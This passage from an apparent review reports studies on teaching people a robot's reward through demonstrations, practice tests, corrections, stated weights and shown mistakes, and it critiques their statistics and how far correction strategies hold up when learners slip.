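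This is good evidence that the adaptive method works for people who can edit a drawing, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from watching them, because only the adaptive teacher also assumed that learners make small edits. In the simulations, Chen and colleagues included a teacher that assumed small edits but did not watch the learner. They left it out of the human experiment because its examples might not be enough for people who depart from the rule.

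Rectangles also make the teacher's job unusually easy because the learner's guess is shown on the screen. A teacher can't see a person's guess about a robot's reward and has to infer it from the person's predictions.

### Tests and corrections for a robot's reward

In 2024, Lee and colleagues built a teaching program that finds and corrects wrong guesses. It had to handle people who answer incorrectly after seeing a demonstration that should have taught them the right answer. In the group's earlier method, each demonstration set a strict limit on what the person could believe. After demonstration A, that method would assume the person believes crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two extra steps. If the person then predicts that the robot will cross mud to avoid a two-step detour, their answer implies they believe mud is no worse than two extra steps. Lee, in *Making Robot Policies Transparent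 to Humans Through Demonstrations*, points out that strict limits cannot handle this conflict because they point in opposite directions.

The 2024 program uses a particle filter instead. Each particle is a set of reward weights that the person might believe in, with a plausibility weight of its own. After the person sees a demonstration, the program multiplies the plausibility weights of all particles that fit it by the same factor, and those of the others by a factor that shrinks the further they are from fitting. The program also treats a wrong prediction as evidence about the person's guess, by assuming that the predicted path scores at least as high as the robot's real path under the reward weights the person believes in. A learner applies the same inequality to a demonstration, with the robot's choice in place of the person's prediction.

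Sometimes an answer conflicts with nearly every particle. After A and B, most particles put the penalty for mud between 2 and 4. If the person then predicts a 6-step detour, the penalty must be at least 6 to fit that answer, and there may be hardly any particles in that range to reweight. The program then resets the filter by adding new particles that fit the answer. Lee and colleagues borrowed the idea from work on robots that track their own position and have to search for it again after someone picks them up and moves them.

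The particles represent what the teacher thinks a person might believe. They don't show whether the person weighs all these possibilities or holds only one. If half the particles are at 5 and half at 7, the person may be undecided between the two, or may be certain of one while the teacher doesn't know which. A teacher could use the same filter for either kind of learner, and the study did not test which kind the participants were.

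The lessons proceed as follows:

1. Show demonstrations for a few related facts about the reward, such as a lower and an upper limit on the penalty for mud.
2. Test each fact in a scene that looks different from the demonstrations and contains distracting clutter, so that copying is difficult.
3. After a wrong answer, show the correct path beside the person's own. Then give a further demonstration of the missed fact in a simple scene, followed by another test.
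4. If the person is wrong again, continue with tests and corrections, without separate demonstrations, until an answer is right.
5. Go on to the next group of facts.

The program works out which fact the person missed by comparing their path with the robot's, so it may pick a fact that the lesson never covered. It chooses both the demonstrations and the extra tests based on which paths the person probably expects.

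Lee and colleagues tested this with 206 people, who learned about the delivery robot and about another robot that could pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently. One group saw only demonstrations. A second group also took tests and saw the correct path after a wrong answer. A third received the full program, with extra demonstrations and tests. The median number of interactions was the same in all three groups, 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard robot. Everyone then predicted the robots' paths in new environments. The analysis covered 68 people in each group.

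| Teaching | Average regret | Delivery robot | Skateboard robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Tests with corrections | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Full program | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The full program led to significantly less regret than demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Tests with corrections fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. We therefore can't tell whether the extra demonstrations helped or whether most of the gain came from the tests and corrections.

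The improvement came mainly from the skateboard robot, which was harder to learn about. The weights in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) imply a penalty per step of about 0.72 on this scale for the skateboard robot and about 0.21 for the delivery robot. Compared with demonstrations alone, the full program therefore saved the equivalent of 0.4 steps per prediction for the skateboard robot and a quarter of a step for the delivery robot.

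The result also depends on the scoring method. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency (Supplementary Material)*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni report that they first considered marking each answer as right or wrong, which produced no significant results. They then chose regret because it also measures how bad a wrong answer is. That reason is sensible, but switching measures after the first showed no significant effect makes the p-value look stronger than it is. The full program may have reduced the size of people's mistakes but not their number.

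Almost everyone needed correction at some point. Of the 70 people who took part in the full program, Lee and colleagues excluded one for answering every test correctly during the lessons. Some of the others' mistakes may have been slips, but a teacher can expect most people to get something wrong.

Participants did not seem to notice how much they had learned. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.41). For the skateboard robot, the average rating was 3.6 out of 5 after demonstrations alone and 3.3 after the full program, even though the full program led to better predictions. Correction can also be discouraging. One participant in the full program wrote, "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong." Someone who holds one guess at a time might feel this way, but so might anyone else, because the program chooses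 demonstrations that people don't expect.

People who received only tests and corrections rated the lessons about the skateboard robot as significantly less usable than people who only watched demonstrations did, and several asked for more demonstrations. Learning that a guess is wrong may be frustrating when people get little help replacing it.

### Telling people the right answer

A teacher who has found a wrong guess could also just tell the person the correct weights. Lee tested this in a follow-up that compared three groups, 204 people in all. One group received only the weights, as numbers and as a bar graph, another received the full program, and the third received both.

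| Teaching | Average regret | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.66 | 4.21 |
| Full program | 0.24 | 3.65 |
| Weights and full program | 0.22 | 4.19 |

People who received only the weights made much worse predictions than the others but felt they understood the robot well. The weights stayed on the screen during the tests, so forgetting them doesn't explain the errors. People seem to have had trouble working out the best path from the weights, especially for the skateboard robot, where they had to compare the whole route with and without the skateboard. The result shows that having the right weights isn't enough to predict what the robot will do. It doesn't show that demonstrations convey the weights better than numbers do, because this group also had no practice and no corrections.

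Statements may work better than demonstrations when the goal is to correct one specific belief. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) covers the reverse case, where a person teaches a robot their preferences and may misjudge what it has learned so far. The robot picks the statement about a preference that most efficiently corrects the person's picture of what it believes. A robot that teaches its own reward could choose statements similarly, such as by telling someone who guesses 7 that it will cross mud to avoid a 4-step detour. That sentence gives the same information as demonstration B, and the listener doesn't have to do any planning.

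### Showing people a wrong path

Narayan tried to correct common mistakes before participants made them. In mathematics teaching, students sometimes learn more when they explain and correct someone else's wrong solution. Narayan adapted this method to Lee and colleagues' lessons and recruited 39 people, whose lessons differed only in the form of the practice tests. Fourteen people predicted the robot's path, 13 predicted it and explained their answer in writing, and 12 saw an incorrect path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one.

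Narayan took the incorrect paths from mistakes people made in the study by Lee and colleagues. If most of the wrong answers to a test followed the same path, Narayan used that path. Otherwise, Narayan looked for different paths that implied the same misconception. In one test, people took two routes through the mud, but both implied that crossing a patch was worth less than two steps.

Showing single-guess learners an incorrect path should help only if their guess predicts it. Someone who guesses 7 and learns that a 4-step detour is wrong gets the same correction as they would from B, but someone who guesses 1 never expected that detour and learns nothing about their mistake. If everyone gets the same lesson, choosing the most common error therefore helps the most people, but a teacher who knows each person's guess could do better.

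The study found no significant differences between the three groups in predictions, perceived understanding or effort. Thirty people returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. Those who had written explanations or corrected wrong paths improved slightly on average, while those who had only made predictions got slightly worse. Narayan concludes from this that the methods improve retention, but these differences were not significant either (p = 0.59 for the number of correct answers and p = 0.23 for regret). Only 8 to 12 people per group took the later test, and Narayan estimates that a proper comparison would need at least 20 per group and perhaps 40.

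The 363 written explanations Narayan collected are more useful for a teacher. Most participants reasoned about features and trade-offs. One of them wrote about "testing my theory of green's value", where green stood for a recharging station. This person evidently had a particular idea and was looking for evidence against it. Other participants only restated the robot's task.

Two people can give the same wrong answer for different reasons and so need different corrections. Someone who misjudges the mud penalty needs a demonstration that contradicts the guess, while someone who copied an earlier path needs to see a similar scene in which the robot behaves differently. A written explanation can help the teacher identify the reason, though some participants wrote very little or didn't make sense. Two readers sorted the explanations into types and agreed on 78% of those they both read, so even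 a careful reader will misclassify some.

### When a correction fails

People's slips can mislead the teacher. Suppose local-edit learners slip on 9% of their answers, the rate Goodman and colleagues estimated for category learning, and learn nothing from an answer the teacher marks as right. The teacher asks about the 4-step detour and then the 2-step detour, corrects the first wrong answer and stops.

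A person whose guess is 1 should get the 4-step question right. If they slip, the teacher shows them the robot crossing. This fits their guess, so they keep it, but the teacher concludes that they have moved to 3. A person whose guess is 5 or 7 and who slips on the same question gives the right answer by accident, so the teacher never corrects their guess. About 9% of the group ends the lesson with a wrong guess. The fixed sequence would have brought all of them to 3, because it doesn't depend on their answers.

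The teacher can avoid this by asking everyone both questions and showing the robot's path after every answer, right or wrong. This is the fixed pair of demonstrations with a prediction before each. It always takes two interactions, so it no longer saves any interactions, but a slip can't end the lesson too early.

Wrong answers can also come from poor planning. In Lee's follow-up study, the people who could see the correct weights still made many mistakes. A teacher who treats every wrong path as a sign of wrong weights would try to correct a guess that is already right. More demonstrations would not damage that guess, but they would take time the person could spend practicing how to plan a path. To tell the two problems apart, the teacher could ask the person to choose between two marked paths, with the steps and mud already counted.

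A learner who gives up one wrong guess may move to another. If people follow Win-Stay, Lose-Sample instead of making small edits, half of those who drop a guess of 5 or 7 after seeing the robot cross will draw 1 as their next guess. If the teacher assumes small edits and stops after that demonstration, a quarter of the whole group will be left with a guess of 1.

A follow-up test catches a new wrong guess only if it covers the limit that guess violates. A memoryless learner who guesses 1 and sees the robot take a 2-step detour may move to 7. This person will answer correctly if the teacher tests the 2-step detour again, so the teacher also has to test the 4-step detour, even if the person got it right earlier. Lee and colleagues test the limit that the person just got wrong. This works for people who keep the rest of what they have learned, but it can miss someone who has replaced the whole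 guess.

A wrong guess is hardest to notice when it leads to the right answer. Three of the four guesses about mud lead to the correct prediction that the robot will cross when the detour adds 6 steps, and all four do when it adds 8. A teacher who tests only these cases will pass nearly everyone. A question can reveal a wrong guess only in an environment where a demonstration would contradict that guess, so the best test questions for mud again use detours that add 2 and 4 steps.

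People can also predict a robot's behavior well without having worked out its reward. After the tests in the 2024 study, Lee asked participants to estimate the reward weights and checked only whether each had the right sign, that is, whether they knew what raises the robot's reward and what lowers it. For the delivery robot, 40 of the 68 people in the full program got the signs right, although the group's predicted paths lost less than one step's worth of reward on average. Some of the rest may have had a good intuitive sense of the robot but struggled to put it into numbers, and others may have copied paths they had seen. A teacher could distinguish the two by asking for predictions in a layout that resembles one of the demonstrations but has a different best path.
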